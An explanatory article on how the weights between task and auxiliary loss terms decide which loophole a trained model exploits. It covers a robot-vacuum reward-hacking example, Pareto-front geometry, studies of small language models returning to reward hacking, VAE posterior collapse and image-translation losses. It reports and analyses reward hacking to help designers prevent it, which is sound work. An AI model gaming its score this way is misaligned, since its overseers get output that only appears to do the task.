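# How the weights between a task objective and auxiliary terms decide which exploit a model learns

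## How a weight in a training objective picks the winning solution

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters, the many numbers inside it, until a score stops improving. The score usually combines a term that measures success at the task with other terms that steer or restrain learning. Each added term is multiplied by a weight that sets how much it counts. Most scores have loopholes, which are ways to score well without doing the task. Which loophole a model learns to use, if any, depends heavily on the weights.

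With a single added term, training searches for whatever makes

J = T + λA

as large as possible. T is the task objective, the part meant to measure success at the job itself. A is the auxiliary term, and λ (lambda) is its coefficient, or weight. Degrave and Korshunova (2021), in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, point out that sums like this are everywhere in machine learning, from penalties on large parameters to the bonuses that keep a game-playing agent trying new moves. Much of the literature works with a loss, a quantity that training makes small, instead of a score. Only the sign changes: minimising a loss is the same as maximising its negative, and a penalty is an auxiliary score that never rises above zero.

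### A cleaning robot with two loopholes

Take a robot vacuum cleaner. Its policy is the rule that turns what it senses into probabilities of doing one thing or another. Its reward is the number it receives for what it did, and reinforcement learning is training that shifts the policy towards behaviour that earns more reward. (In the formal version that Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use, training maximises the expected return: the rewards of a whole run added up, with later ones counting for less.)

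Suppose the designers of a robot vacuum reward it for dirt picked up (T) and for battery charge left at the end of the day (A), both on a scale from 0 to 1. They intend the robot to go over the whole floor once, which scores T = 0.90 and A = 0.50. But the robot could also tip its bin out on the carpet and vacuum up the same dirt until the battery is flat (exploit X, with T = 1.00 and A = 0), or sit on its charger and pick up only the crumbs within reach (exploit Y, with T = 0.10 and A = 1.00). An exploit is a specific behaviour like these. It leads to a degenerate optimum, the general term for a solution that scores well on the weighted sum while failing at what the designers wanted. When the score is a reward in reinforcement learning, researchers call this reward hacking.

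For a fixed behaviour, T and A do not change as λ varies, so its total J is a straight line in λ that starts at height T and has slope A. Exploit X's line is flat at 1.00, while exploit Y's starts near the bottom and climbs steeply. At any given weight, the best solution is the one with the highest line. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows the same relationship for policies in general, with the winners' lines forming the upper surface of all the lines.

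| λ | Exploit X | Intended | Exploit Y | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.20 | X |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | X and intended tie |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.00 | intended |
| 1.6 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 1.70 | intended and Y tie |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2.10 | Y |

Below λ = 0.2 the best robot dumps its bin. Between 0.2 and 1.6 the best robot cleans the floor, and above 1.6 it sits on the charger. The two boundaries are switching points, weights at which two solutions score equally. For any pair of solutions the switching point is the gap in task score divided by the opposite gap in auxiliary score:

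λ* = (T₁ − T₂) / (A₂ − A₁)

For X against the intended solution, that gives 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2. If an exploit has the same auxiliary score as honest work and a higher task score, the two lines are parallel and the exploit wins at every weight. For example, if a robot that cheats gets a higher task score than a robot that cleans and uses exactly as much power, a battery bonus can't change which one wins.

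With two auxiliary terms, there are two weights to set, and the switching points become lines across a plane. This is probably one reason designers so easily misweight hand-built rewards for tasks like driving or traffic control.

### When no weight works

In a flat with thick carpets, honest cleaning collects less and drains the battery faster, so the intended solution scores T = 0.60 and A = 0.20. The exploits score the same as before. Honest cleaning beats X only if 0.60 + 0.20λ > 1.00, which requires λ > 2. It beats Y only if 0.60 + 0.20λ > 0.10 + λ, which requires λ < 0.625. No λ satisfies both conditions, so an exploit always wins. X wins below λ = 0.9 and Y wins above it. At λ = 0.9, both exploits score 1.00 and honest cleaning scores 0.78.

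This seems odd at first, because neither exploit beats honest cleaning on both scores. X leaves less charge in the battery than honest cleaning does, and Y picks up less dirt. Honest cleaning is still on the Pareto front, the trade-off curve made up of the solutions that no other solution matches or beats on both scores.

Each solution is a point on a graph with T on one axis and A on the other. The convex hull of these points is the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them all. Maximising T + λA is equivalent to sliding a straight line in from the high-scoring side, at a tilt set by λ, until it touches a point. The line can only touch points on the edge of the hull, so a solution inside the hull cannot win at any λ. In the carpeted flat, the edge from X to Y passes through T = 0.82 at A = 0.20. Honest cleaning has T = 0.60 at that A, so it lies inside the hull. In the first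 flat, the line from X to Y passes through T = 0.55 at A = 0.50, and honest cleaning, at T = 0.90, lies well outside that line.

The *Survey* gives an example that involves no cheating. A mine owner can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with some of both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it keeps both groups of clients partly satisfied. If the mixed site is poor enough, no pair of prices per kilo will make it the most valuable of the three.

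The solution that maximizes the weighted sum J always has the highest task score among all solutions with at least its auxiliary score, since any of them with a higher task score would also have a higher J. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, an operations research paper, calls multipliers "fail-safe" for this reason, but also warns that they will not find a solution to every problem.

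The trade-off curve has no such hollows when all the losses are convex (bowl-shaped) functions of the parameters, and *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) notes that sweeping the weights then explores the whole curve. Neural networks are not convex in their parameters, but making them larger can help. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a linear network that learns several tasks through one shared layer. If the layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, the network can do its best on all of them at once, so the trade-off curve shrinks to a single point and any weights will lead to it. If the layer is narrower, the tasks compete for its capacity. The achievable results then form several curved surfaces that meet in valleys, and a balanced solution can lie at the bottom of a valley, where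 no weights reach it.

This can still happen in large models. The result about width applies to tasks that a big enough network can do well at the same time, but many auxiliary terms inherently conflict with the task. Even a very capable robot cannot clean without using some of its charge, and a penalty for changing a model's behaviour conflicts with any task that requires a change.

Degrave and Korshunova argue more bluntly that nobody can plot the trade-off curve of a real network in practice, so nobody knows whether a given weight is tunable at all. They say an engineer who sees wild results will usually conclude that the weight needs more tuning. Their follow-up post recommends replacing the weight with a limit, so that training minimises the main loss while keeping the second loss below a chosen value. The robot in the carpeted flat would then have to collect as much dirt as possible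 with at least 0.20 of its battery left. X fails this condition and Y picks up only 0.10, so honest cleaning, which could not win under any weight, wins with 0.60.

It is hard to enforce such a limit with gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that improves the score fastest. Solving for the matching λ in advance and fixing it brings back the weighted sum. Raising λ while the model violates the limit and lowering it while the model meets the limit makes the model swing back and forth if the curve is hollow. The version they recommend, which John Platt and Alan Barr published in 1988, damps these swings so that training settles.

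If the robot may choose its behaviour at random each morning, it can tip out its bin on four days in five and sit on the charger on the fifth. That averages T = 0.82 and A = 0.20, which meets the limit and beats honest cleaning. Hu and colleagues propose randomisation as a remedy for hollows, and it works for their problem because the losses there are what the user cares about. When the scores have loopholes, randomisation can instead mix two exploits, so that the robot never cleans.

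Another solution is to gate the reward terms instead of adding them together. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs and how to repair them, describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The repair was a gate that tied the other parts of the reward to a correct answer, so the model could no longer earn easy points from those parts alone.

### What happens as the weight rises

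One fact holds for every weighted sum, whatever the model: as λ goes up, the winner's auxiliary score never goes down. Let solution 1 win at weight λ₁ and solution 2 at a larger weight λ₂. Winning means that

T₁ + λ₁A₁ ≥ T₂ + λ₁A₂

T₂ + λ₂A₂ ≥ T₁ + λ₂A₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling the T's gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(A₂ − A₁) ≥ 0. The first bracket is positive, so A₂ ≥ A₁. Substituting this into the first line gives T₁ ≥ T₂, so the task score never rises as the weight increases. *Trade-off Invariance Principle for minimizers of regularized functionals* (Fornasier, Klemenc and Scagliotti, 2024) proves that the two scores move in these same directions for any set of solutions, without assuming convexity. It also shows that winners with different auxiliary scores can tie at no more than countably many weights, so a weight chosen at random will almost never fall exactly on a switching point.

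This fact concerns only the auxiliary score, not the quality of the behaviour. As λ increases in the first flat, the best robot's battery score rises from 0 to 0.50 to 1.00, but its behaviour changes from cheating to cleaning to doing nothing.

Whether the winning solution changes gradually or in jumps depends on which intermediate solutions exist and how they score. With three separate behaviours it has to jump. But suppose the robot can rest for any share s of the day, with A = s, and the first interruptions barely lower T, so that T = 1 − s². Then J = 1 − s² + λs, which is highest at s = λ/2. A weight of 0.5 gives a robot that rests for a quarter of the day, and a weight of 1 gives one that rests for half of it. Now suppose instead that the first interruptions lower T the most, so that T = (1 − s)². T is the same as before at the two extremes but lower everywhere in between. At λ = 1,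 resting for half the day scores 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75, while never resting and always resting both score 1.00. The best share of rest therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as λ passes 1, and no share in between is best at any weight.

*Multiobjective Optimization and Phase Transitions* (Seoane and Solé, 2015) sorts these cases by the shape of the trade-off curve. If the curve bulges outwards everywhere, the best solution changes smoothly as the weights change. A sharp corner keeps the same solution best over a range of weights. A hollow makes the best solution jump at a particular weight, much as water turns to steam at one temperature. The paper's example is a network of points on a circle, where links cost money and long routes take time. The weights on these two objectives add up to 1. As weight shifted from one to the other, the best network jumped at about 0.34. At about 0.59, the curve ended abruptly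 at the fully connected network, where the best network changed without a jump but its rate of change shifted suddenly.

Trained networks show jumps too. In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with a penalty on the squared size of its parameters. The degenerate optimum of that penalty is a network with every parameter at zero, which recognises nothing. They raised the penalty's weight in small steps and trained to convergence at each one. The error rose gradually except at five pronounced jumps, and at each jump the network lost the ability to recognise particular digits rather than getting slightly worse at all of them.

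### KL divergence, entropy and the reference model

Two auxiliary terms come up so often in the training of language models that they need definitions of their own. Both are about probabilities.

Entropy measures how spread out a model's choices are. If a model opens its replies with "Hello" half the time and "Hi" the other half, its entropy is 0.69 (all figures here use natural logarithms). At 90% "Hello" and 10% "Hi" it is 0.33, and if the model always writes "Hello" it is zero. An entropy bonus, weighted by a coefficient usually written α, rewards a model for spreading out its choices.

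KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when they are equal. Moving from 50/50 to 90/10 in the greeting example gives 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the order matters.

In language models, the KL term usually measures distance from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before the current round of training. If the frozen copy is the model that greets 50/50 and the penalty's coefficient β is 0.1, the shift to 90/10 subtracts 0.1 × 0.37 = 0.037 points from the score. The shift therefore raises the total score only if it increases the average task reward by more than 0.037. In other kinds of model, the KL term measures distance from a prior, a fixed distribution that the designers choose in advance.

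Entropy bonuses and KL penalties behave differently from the robot's battery bonus. Karwowski and colleagues describe each policy in a small simulated world by how often it takes each action in each situation. They show that the available policies form a many-sided solid with the non-random policies at its corners. Plain reward is linear on that solid, so at least one corner is always optimal, and when the reward changes enough the optimum jumps from one corner to another. Entropy is curved, so adding it moves the optimum off the corner. For example, if one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, the best policy takes the better action about 88% of the time with an entropy weight of α = 0.5 and about 62% of the time with α = 2, and the share changes smoothly in between. The share follows an exponential formula, and a KL penalty leads to a similar one centred on the reference model. Jumps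 can still occur when the policy is a neural network, because the network's parameters do not map neatly onto probabilities.

### The best solution and the one training reaches

The discussion so far covers which solution scores best, but training may not find that solution. Training improves the model step by step from a starting point rather than comparing all solutions, so it can stop at one that scores better than similar solutions but not best overall.

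For the robot whose curve sags, with J = (1 − s)² + λs, small steps uphill lead towards more rest if s is above 1 − λ/2 and towards less rest if it is below. At λ = 0.8, never resting gives the highest score, 1.0. But a robot that starts out resting for 70% of the day is above the dividing line at s = 0.6, so training moves it to permanent rest, which scores only 0.8. If the weight is raised, a robot that never rests stays that way until λ reaches 2, although permanent rest scores higher once λ passes 1. Once the robot rests all day, lowering the weight does not get it working again as long as the weight stays positive.

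Degrave and Korshunova describe the general case with a pebble on a tilted plane. If the trade-off curve is hollow, the pebble rolls to one end or the other, and changing the weight mostly changes how many starting points lead to each end. Ersoy and colleagues derive a formula for the weight at which two solutions tie. They note that the jump from one to the other typically comes later, by an amount that depends on the learning rate (the size of each training step), the algorithm and the starting point. In their own tests on a small digit network, three separately trained networks jumped at the same weights, so the starting point mattered little, and a tenfold higher learning rate did not change the jumps.

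In reinforcement learning, exploration also matters. The model learns from behaviour it has tried, so a robot that never happens to tip out its bin will never learn exploit X, however well X would score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that what a system finds depends on which behaviours are accessible to it and how effective its search is.

The outcome also depends on how long and how hard a policy is trained. Karwowski and colleagues trained policies on a flawed reward in thousands of small simulated worlds, and increased the optimisation pressure by lowering a regularising coefficient, which in one version was the α on an entropy bonus. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as the pressure grew. An early-stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending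 on the type and size of the world.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports perhaps the cleanest separation of the two questions. Its experiments used small language models that could either solve tasks properly or hack the reward, and that solved them properly for a while before returning to hacking. The researchers limited how many correct rollouts (complete attempts at a task) could contribute to each training update, and lowered that limit from 50 to 10 without changing the reward for a correct answer or a hack. Lower limits shortened the phase of proper solving and brought hacking back sooner in both models tested. With easier tasks, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them properly to the end of the run, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got fewer answers right and still returned to hacking.

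## Variational autoencoders: the weight above which the code is ignored

The robot's switching points came from invented scores. For the variational autoencoder, a common type of network, researchers can calculate the critical weight from the training data, and several groups have compared the result with trained networks.

### How a variational autoencoder works

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress each example, such as an image, into a short list of numbers, called the code, and to rebuild the example from it. One network, the encoder, takes the image and outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the code. The VAE then samples each number from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. A second network, the decoder, turns the code back into an image, and the reconstruction loss measures how far this image is from the original.

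The other part of the loss is the KL divergence of the encoder's bell curves from a prior, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the same for every image. For a number with mean μ and variance s², the KL is ½(μ² + s² − ln s² − 1), which is zero only if μ = 0 and s² = 1. Training minimises

reconstruction loss + β × KL

The KL term lets the network also make new images. After training, a user draws a code from the prior and runs the decoder on it, which works only if the codes in training looked like draws from the prior. The original VAE fixes β, the weight on the KL term, at 1. Irina Higgins and colleagues made the weight adjustable in the β-VAE in 2016, partly because a larger β can make each number in the code track a single feature of the data.

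If β is too high, the encoder outputs mean 0 and variance 1 for every image. The KL is then zero, but the code is noise, so the best a simple decoder can do is produce the average image every time. Researchers call this posterior collapse because the posterior (the encoder's distribution for a given image) has become identical to the prior.

If β is too low, the encoder can use tiny variances and widely scattered means. The code then records the noise in the training images along with their content. The codes may also stop resembling the prior, so a code drawn from the prior can be unlike any the decoder was trained on. In *λ-VAE*, Demisse (2026) trained the same small network on handwritten digits at three values of β. Of the 30 numbers in its code, 18 stayed in use at β = 0.5, 14 at β = 1 and 11 at β = 2. The code at β = 0.5 carried about 50% more information than the code at β = 1, but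 the codes had drifted from the prior and the network scored worse on test images.

### Which directions stay in the code

Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, solved the case where the encoder and decoder are linear, meaning each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Any dataset can be split into uncorrelated directions of variation. In a set of photographs, one might be overall brightness. The loss of a linear VAE splits along the same directions, so each can be treated separately.

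Suppose the data have variance v along some direction. The decoder models its output error as random noise of variance σ², so the reconstruction loss is the squared error divided by 2σ². The encoder represents the data's position along the direction as one number in the code and adds noise to it. Scaling this noisy number does not affect the reconstruction, because the decoder can undo the scaling. The KL is smallest when the number's total variance, including the noise, is 1, like the prior's.

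Let r be the share of that variance that is noise. The average of μ² is then 1 − r and s² is r, so the KL formula gives −½ ln r. The best linear decoder recovers all but a share r of the data's variance, which leaves a squared error of rv. The loss for this direction is therefore

L(r) = rv / 2σ² − (β/2) ln r

with r between 0 and 1. At r = 1 the code carries nothing about the direction. The slope of L is v/2σ² − β/2r, which is zero at r = βσ²/v. If v is larger than βσ², this point is below 1 and the direction stays in the code. Otherwise the loss keeps falling all the way to r = 1, so the best code leaves the direction out. A direction stays in the code only while

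v > βσ²

For data with four directions of variance 9, 4, 1 and 0.25, and a decoder noise variance of 1, the best network reproduces these shares of the variance:

| β | Variance 9 | Variance 4 | Variance 1 | Variance 0.25 | Total KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 44% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, leaving out the direction with variance 4 adds 4/2 = 2 to the reconstruction loss. A code that reproduced half of that variance would reduce this to 1 but add a KL of 0.35, weighted by β. The total would be 1.69 at β = 2, which is less than 2, so the model keeps the direction, but at β = 5 it would be 2.73, so the model drops it. Keeping all four directions would require a β below 0.25, and even the original VAE, with β = 1, keeps only the first two.

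Wang and Ziyin point out that losing some directions can be useful, because the weakest ones are often noise. They think only complete collapse should always be avoided. But each surviving direction still loses βσ² of its variance, which is why the strongest direction in the table is down to 44% at β = 5.

The rule also worked well for small nonlinear networks. Wang and Ziyin trained VAEs with two-layer encoders and decoders on handwritten digits, with σ² = 1. The largest variance in the data was 5.12, so by the rule the last direction should drop out at β = 5.12. The networks collapsed completely at around β = 5. The generated digits became blurrier and more alike as β approached that value, and above it every output was the same image.

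### Collapse as a phase transition

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, reached a similar rule without assuming linear networks. The collapsed solution is stable if every small change to the encoder and decoder makes the loss worse. If some small change improves the loss, training can escape. They found that collapse is stable when βσ² exceeds the largest variance in any direction of the data, which is the linear rule applied to the direction of largest variance.

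They tested it in three settings:

| Data | What they varied | Predicted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 8 dimensions | σ² | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, shrunk to 8 × 8 grey pixels | σ² | 23.78 |
| Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing | β, with σ² = 1 | 22.15 |

The first two used ordinary layered networks, and the third used convolutional networks, the standard type for images. In each case, the trained networks' loss reached that of the collapsed solution near the predicted threshold, and the variances in the code all went to 1. Li and colleagues show this agreement in plots but do not quantify the error, so its precision is hard to judge.

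Their abstract describes a discontinuity in the KL at the threshold, but the curves in the paper show the KL shrinking smoothly to zero and staying there. Only its slope changes abruptly. This matches the linear calculation, where the KL for one direction is ½ ln(v/βσ²), which falls to zero without a jump. So as β rises, the code becomes nearly empty well before it collapses completely. In the curve that Li and colleagues fitted to the clothing pictures, the KL is about 1.8 at β = 5 and 0.7 at β = 10, although full collapse comes only at β = 22.

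In a nonlinear network, the collapsed solution can be stable without being the best one. Wang and Ziyin proved that this can't happen in linear networks. Suppose the data form 100 tight clusters, each 10 units from the origin along its own axis. No direction has a variance above 1, so with σ² = 1 collapse is stable for any β above 1. But a nonlinear network could use the code to record which cluster each example belongs to. That would add about 5 units of KL and remove nearly all of the reconstruction loss, which is 49.5 without a code. Using the code therefore remains better until β is above 9. For weights between 1 and 9, a run that starts near collapse can stay there even though a better solution exists.

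This makes the experiments a little harder to interpret. The trained networks collapsed above the threshold, but a better solution may exist that training never found.

### More data and longer training

A collapsed model might seem to need more data. Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, found that above a certain β no amount of data helps. They analysed a linear VAE on data with a signal of variance ρ along one hidden direction and background noise of variance η in every direction. The variance along the signal's direction is the sum of the two, so with σ² = 1 the rule puts the threshold at

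β = ρ + η

The paper adds an analysis of limited datasets, in which the number of examples and the number of input dimensions both become very large while the ratio between them stays fixed. With ρ = η = 1, the threshold for β is 2. As β rises towards 2, the network needs more and more examples per dimension before it learns anything about the signal. Above 2, it never learns the signal, however many examples it gets. The derivation uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics, but its results closely matched simulations with 5,000 input dimensions.

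With plenty of data, the best weight for recovering the signal is β = η. By the earlier calculation, the decoder reproduces a variance of v − βσ² along a direction it keeps, which here is ρ + η − β. At β = η this equals ρ, so the KL term removes exactly the noise and leaves the signal. With less data the best weight is higher. Among the values tried, β = 1.5 did best between about 1 and 2.6 examples per dimension, and β = 1 did best beyond that.

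Ichikawa and Hukushima saw the same pattern in nonlinear VAEs trained on images of digits and clothing. As the dataset grew, collapse came at a higher β, and the best β moved towards their estimate of the noise. So a calculation that assumes unlimited data probably overestimates the weight at which a model trained on a small dataset starts to ignore the code.

Training for longer doesn't help either, at least in the linear model. Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE*, followed training step by step, with each example used once, and proved that the collapsed state is stable when β is above ρ + η, however long training runs. They also worked out that if β is below η and the code has one more number than it needs, the extra number starts to record background noise. This follows from the same rule, because a pure noise direction has variance η and stays in the code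 when η is greater than β.

### The decoder's noise variance is a second weight

The rule contains β and σ² only as a product. Multiplying the whole loss by σ², which does not change the best solution as long as σ² is fixed, shows why:

½ × squared error + βσ² × KL

Doubling σ² therefore has the same effect as doubling β. In the example with four directions, leaving β at 1 but setting σ² to 10 causes the same complete collapse as setting β to 10. σ² is easier to overlook because it looks like a description of the data, and many programs fix it at 1. The scale of the data also matters. Changing pixel values from a range of 0–255 to 0–1 divides every variance by about 65,000, so if σ² stays the same, a β that kept every direction may now keep none.

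In 2019, James Lucas and colleagues suggested letting the network learn the noise variance σ², but Wang and Ziyin showed that this does not always prevent collapse. The best σ² for a collapsed decoder is the average variance across all directions, which is 3.56 in the four-direction example. Collapse therefore becomes stable once 3.56β exceeds 9, at a β of about 2.5. With σ² fixed at 1, the threshold was a β of 9. Learning σ² makes collapse easier in this example because the learned value is larger than the fixed one.

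A β below 1 rules out complete collapse when the network learns σ², because the average variance across directions cannot exceed the largest. At β = 1, complete collapse is still possible if every direction has the same variance. But if the code has as many numbers as the data have directions, a β below 1 drives the learned noise variance towards zero. The decoder's output distribution then allows for almost no error, and the KL term hardly matters. A code with fewer numbers avoids this problem.

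### Where the calculation stops holding

The simple rule assumes that the decoder gets information about the image only from the code, but many decoders have another source. The decoder in a conditional VAE, for example, might also receive one quarter of a picture and have to fill in the other three quarters. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2023) proved that in the linear case, only the variance that cannot be predicted from the visible input then counts. If the visible quarter predicts 80% of the variance in a direction with variance 9, only 1.8 is left, and the direction drops out at β = 1.8 instead of 9. In the paper's tests on digits, networks trained only on 1s collapsed more than networks trained only on 7s, as expected, since less of the variance in the 1s was unpredictable.

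Dang and colleagues also studied VAEs with two layers of code, where a second code summarises the first and each layer has its own KL weight. Raising the weight on the second code's KL makes the model ignore that code, as usual, but raising the weight on the first code's KL can keep the second code in use. The first KL term compares the first code with the prediction made from the second, so it acts like a reconstruction loss for the second code.

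They disagree with Wang and Ziyin about whether learning the encoder's variances helps cause collapse. In a linear VAE trained on digits at β = 4, three of the five numbers in the code collapsed when the network learned the variances, and none did when they were fixed. But the same threshold determines which directions survive in the best solution in both versions. Fixing the variances at equal values lets the network spread the surviving directions over all five numbers, so the disagreement seems to be more about what counts as collapse than about when information disappears.

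The rule fails more seriously for autoregressive decoders, which produce an image one pixel at a time, or a text one word at a time, and predict each piece from the pieces before it. A strong enough autoregressive decoder can model the data without any code. Using the code then adds KL without improving the reconstruction, so ignoring it gives a lower loss at every β above zero. Similarly, a cheating robot that uses as much battery as an honest one scores higher at every battery bonus.

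A model's overall score may not reveal how much of its code has collapsed. Demisse reports two networks with autoregressive decoders, trained on small photographs, that scored 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension on test images (lower is better). In the first, a standard VAE, 378 of the 512 numbers in the code had collapsed, while none had in the second, which used a method described below.

Language models make this worse, because training often starts from a model that already writes well without a code. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) points out that a solution that ignores the code achieves the best possible value of the objective and is close to where training starts.

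The oldest remedy for text models is KL annealing, which Samuel Bowman and colleagues proposed in 2015. Training starts with β = 0 and raises it gradually to 1, so the decoder can come to depend on the code before the KL term penalizes using it. In the linear model, Ichikawa and Hukushima found that a well-chosen schedule speeds up training and a very slow one delays it, but the final solution is the same as with a constant weight. Annealing therefore cannot keep the code in use there if the final β is above the threshold. It can help more in nonlinear networks, where several solutions may be stable. In the example with 100 clusters, a run that began at β = 0 could learn to record the clusters in the code and might still record them at β = 5.

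Another early remedy, free bits, changes the objective. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) describes the method as setting a minimum KL for each number in the code and removing the KL term's gradient for any number whose KL falls below it. Removing more information from that number then doesn't lower the loss.

*Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) uses a decoder that produces all the words in parallel. The decoder cannot rely on earlier words, so the order and structure of the text have to come through the code. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (2025) keeps the architecture unchanged and adds a "latent reconstruction" loss. Song, Kim and Lee tested it on five image datasets.

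Demisse instead reduces the noise used to draw the code. The program raises the standard deviation of each number's noise to a power above 1, which makes it smaller, while the KL term still uses the original value. (The λ in the paper's title is this power, not a weight.) The number of collapsed entries fell from 16 to 1 out of 30 on handwritten digits, and from 173 to 0 out of 512 on small photographs. But a separate setting controls the method's strength, and adjusting it brought back the old trade-off. On a dataset of handwritten characters, the strongest setting gave the sharpest reconstructions, but images generated from the prior were clearly worse than at a milder setting because the codes had moved away from the prior.

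## Image translation: reconstruction weights and hidden messages

In image translation, the reconstruction loss competes with a term that rewards realistic output, while in a VAE it competes with a limit on the code.

Image translation means turning one kind of picture into another, such as a street map into an aerial photograph. A network called the generator makes the new image. A second network, the discriminator, trains alongside it to tell real images from generated ones. The generator's adversarial loss is high when the discriminator spots its images as fakes. This measures only whether the output looks real, so a second term ties the output to the input. The generator minimises

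adversarial loss + λ × reconstruction loss

If the training data contain matched pairs, the reconstruction loss can compare the output with the correct image pixel by pixel. Without matched pairs, another network can rebuild the input from the output, and the loss measures the error in the rebuilt image.

### Matched pairs

*Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) introduced pix2pix, a method trained on matched pairs of images. Its reconstruction loss is the average absolute difference between the output's pixels and those of the correct image. One task was to generate photographs of street scenes from label maps, which mark each region as road, car, tree and so on.

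With λ = 0 and a discriminator that saw only the output, the generator made nearly the same picture for every label map. A realistic picture satisfies that adversarial loss whether or not it matches the input. The researchers scored the results with a recognition program, which correctly labelled 22% of pixels in photographs generated at λ = 0, 64% with the reconstruction loss added, and 80% in real photographs.

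Another fix was to show the discriminator the label map too. It could then reject a photograph that didn't match the map, so the generator no longer benefited from ignoring its input, even at λ = 0, and the score rose to 57%. These images were sharp but sometimes contained artefacts, which became rarer at λ = 100.

With the reconstruction loss alone, the photographs were blurry and greyish. A label map shows where a bus is but not its colour. Suppose a pixel on the bus is equally likely to be dark (0) or light (1). A guess of grey (0.5) has a squared error of 0.25 either way, which is lower than the average of 0.5 for a guess of 0 or 1, even if no real bus is grey. Isola and colleagues used absolute differences because they blur less than squared ones, but the loss still favoured middling colours. In one example, a bus came out grey with this loss alone and red when they added an adversarial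 loss applied to single pixels.

They also trained networks for the reverse task, from photographs to labels. These are the shares of correctly labelled pixels, with a discriminator that saw the input:

| Loss | Labels to photo | Photo to labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 42% | 86% |
| Adversarial only (λ = 0) | 57% | 74% |
| Both (λ = 100) | 66% | 83% |

The reconstruction loss worked best on its own in the reverse task, probably because a photograph leaves little doubt about the right labels, so there are few plausible outputs to average over.

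These experiments varied the weight, but tested only λ = 0, λ = 100 and no adversarial term. They show which bad solution the model learns at each end of the range, but not the weight at which it switches from one to the other.

### Why no weight removes both blur and invention

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that tuning cannot remove both blur and invented detail. Distortion is the average error between the output and the right answer. Perceptual quality is higher when the distribution of outputs is closer to the distribution of real images. Whatever error measure the designer picks, requiring lower distortion can worsen the best achievable perceptual quality but never improve it. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) explains that this is because a stricter limit on distortion leaves fewer networks to choose from.

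The bus pixel can illustrate this. Let the generator output either 0.5 − t or 0.5 + t at random. Its average squared error is then 0.25 + t². As a measure of how unrealistic the pixel is, take the squared distance to the nearest real value, (0.5 − t)². The weighted sum

(0.5 − t)² + λ(0.25 + t²)

is lowest at t = 0.5 / (1 + λ), which gives these results:

| λ | Output | Lack of realism | Squared error |
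|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.40 or 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At λ = 0 the bus always has a realistic colour, but the colour is wrong half the time. As λ rises, the bus fades to grey. The change is gradual because the trade-off curve has no hollow, which Blau and Michaeli showed to be true in general for suitable measures of realism. (Real networks may still jump, since they can't produce every possible output.)

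They also found that the trade-off is steepest where distortion is already low. In the table, reducing the error from 0.31 to 0.26 worsens realism by 0.10, and removing the last 0.01 worsens it by another 0.09. Error measures that compare the content of images instead of raw pixels tend to weaken the trade-off but don't remove it.

More information about the original image helps the generator reconstruct it. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes a later version of the result that adds a third quantity, the rate, which limits how much of this information the reconstruction can use. If the generator had information showing that the bus was light, it could produce a bus that was both realistic and correct. When training rewards a network for rebuilding an image, one way to score well is to pass along the missing information in a hidden form.

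### Images without matching pairs

Matched pairs of images are often impossible to get. For example, no photographs show the scenes Monet painted as he saw them. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN for such cases. One generator can turn photographs into paintings while a second turns paintings into photographs. The cycle-consistency loss measures how much each image changes after passing through both generators. Its weight was λ = 10 in all the paper's experiments.

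Zhu and colleagues tested the two terms by removing each one instead of trying other weights. Without the cycle loss, the generator made the same label map for every street photograph. That map still labelled 53% of pixels correctly, compared with 58% for the full method, probably because roads and buildings appear in similar places in most street scenes. An engineer who looked only at this score could easily have missed the failure.

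With the cycle loss alone, the outputs didn't look like label maps, and only 10% of pixels were correct. The cycle loss doesn't require any translation, because two generators that both return their input unchanged make a perfect round trip.

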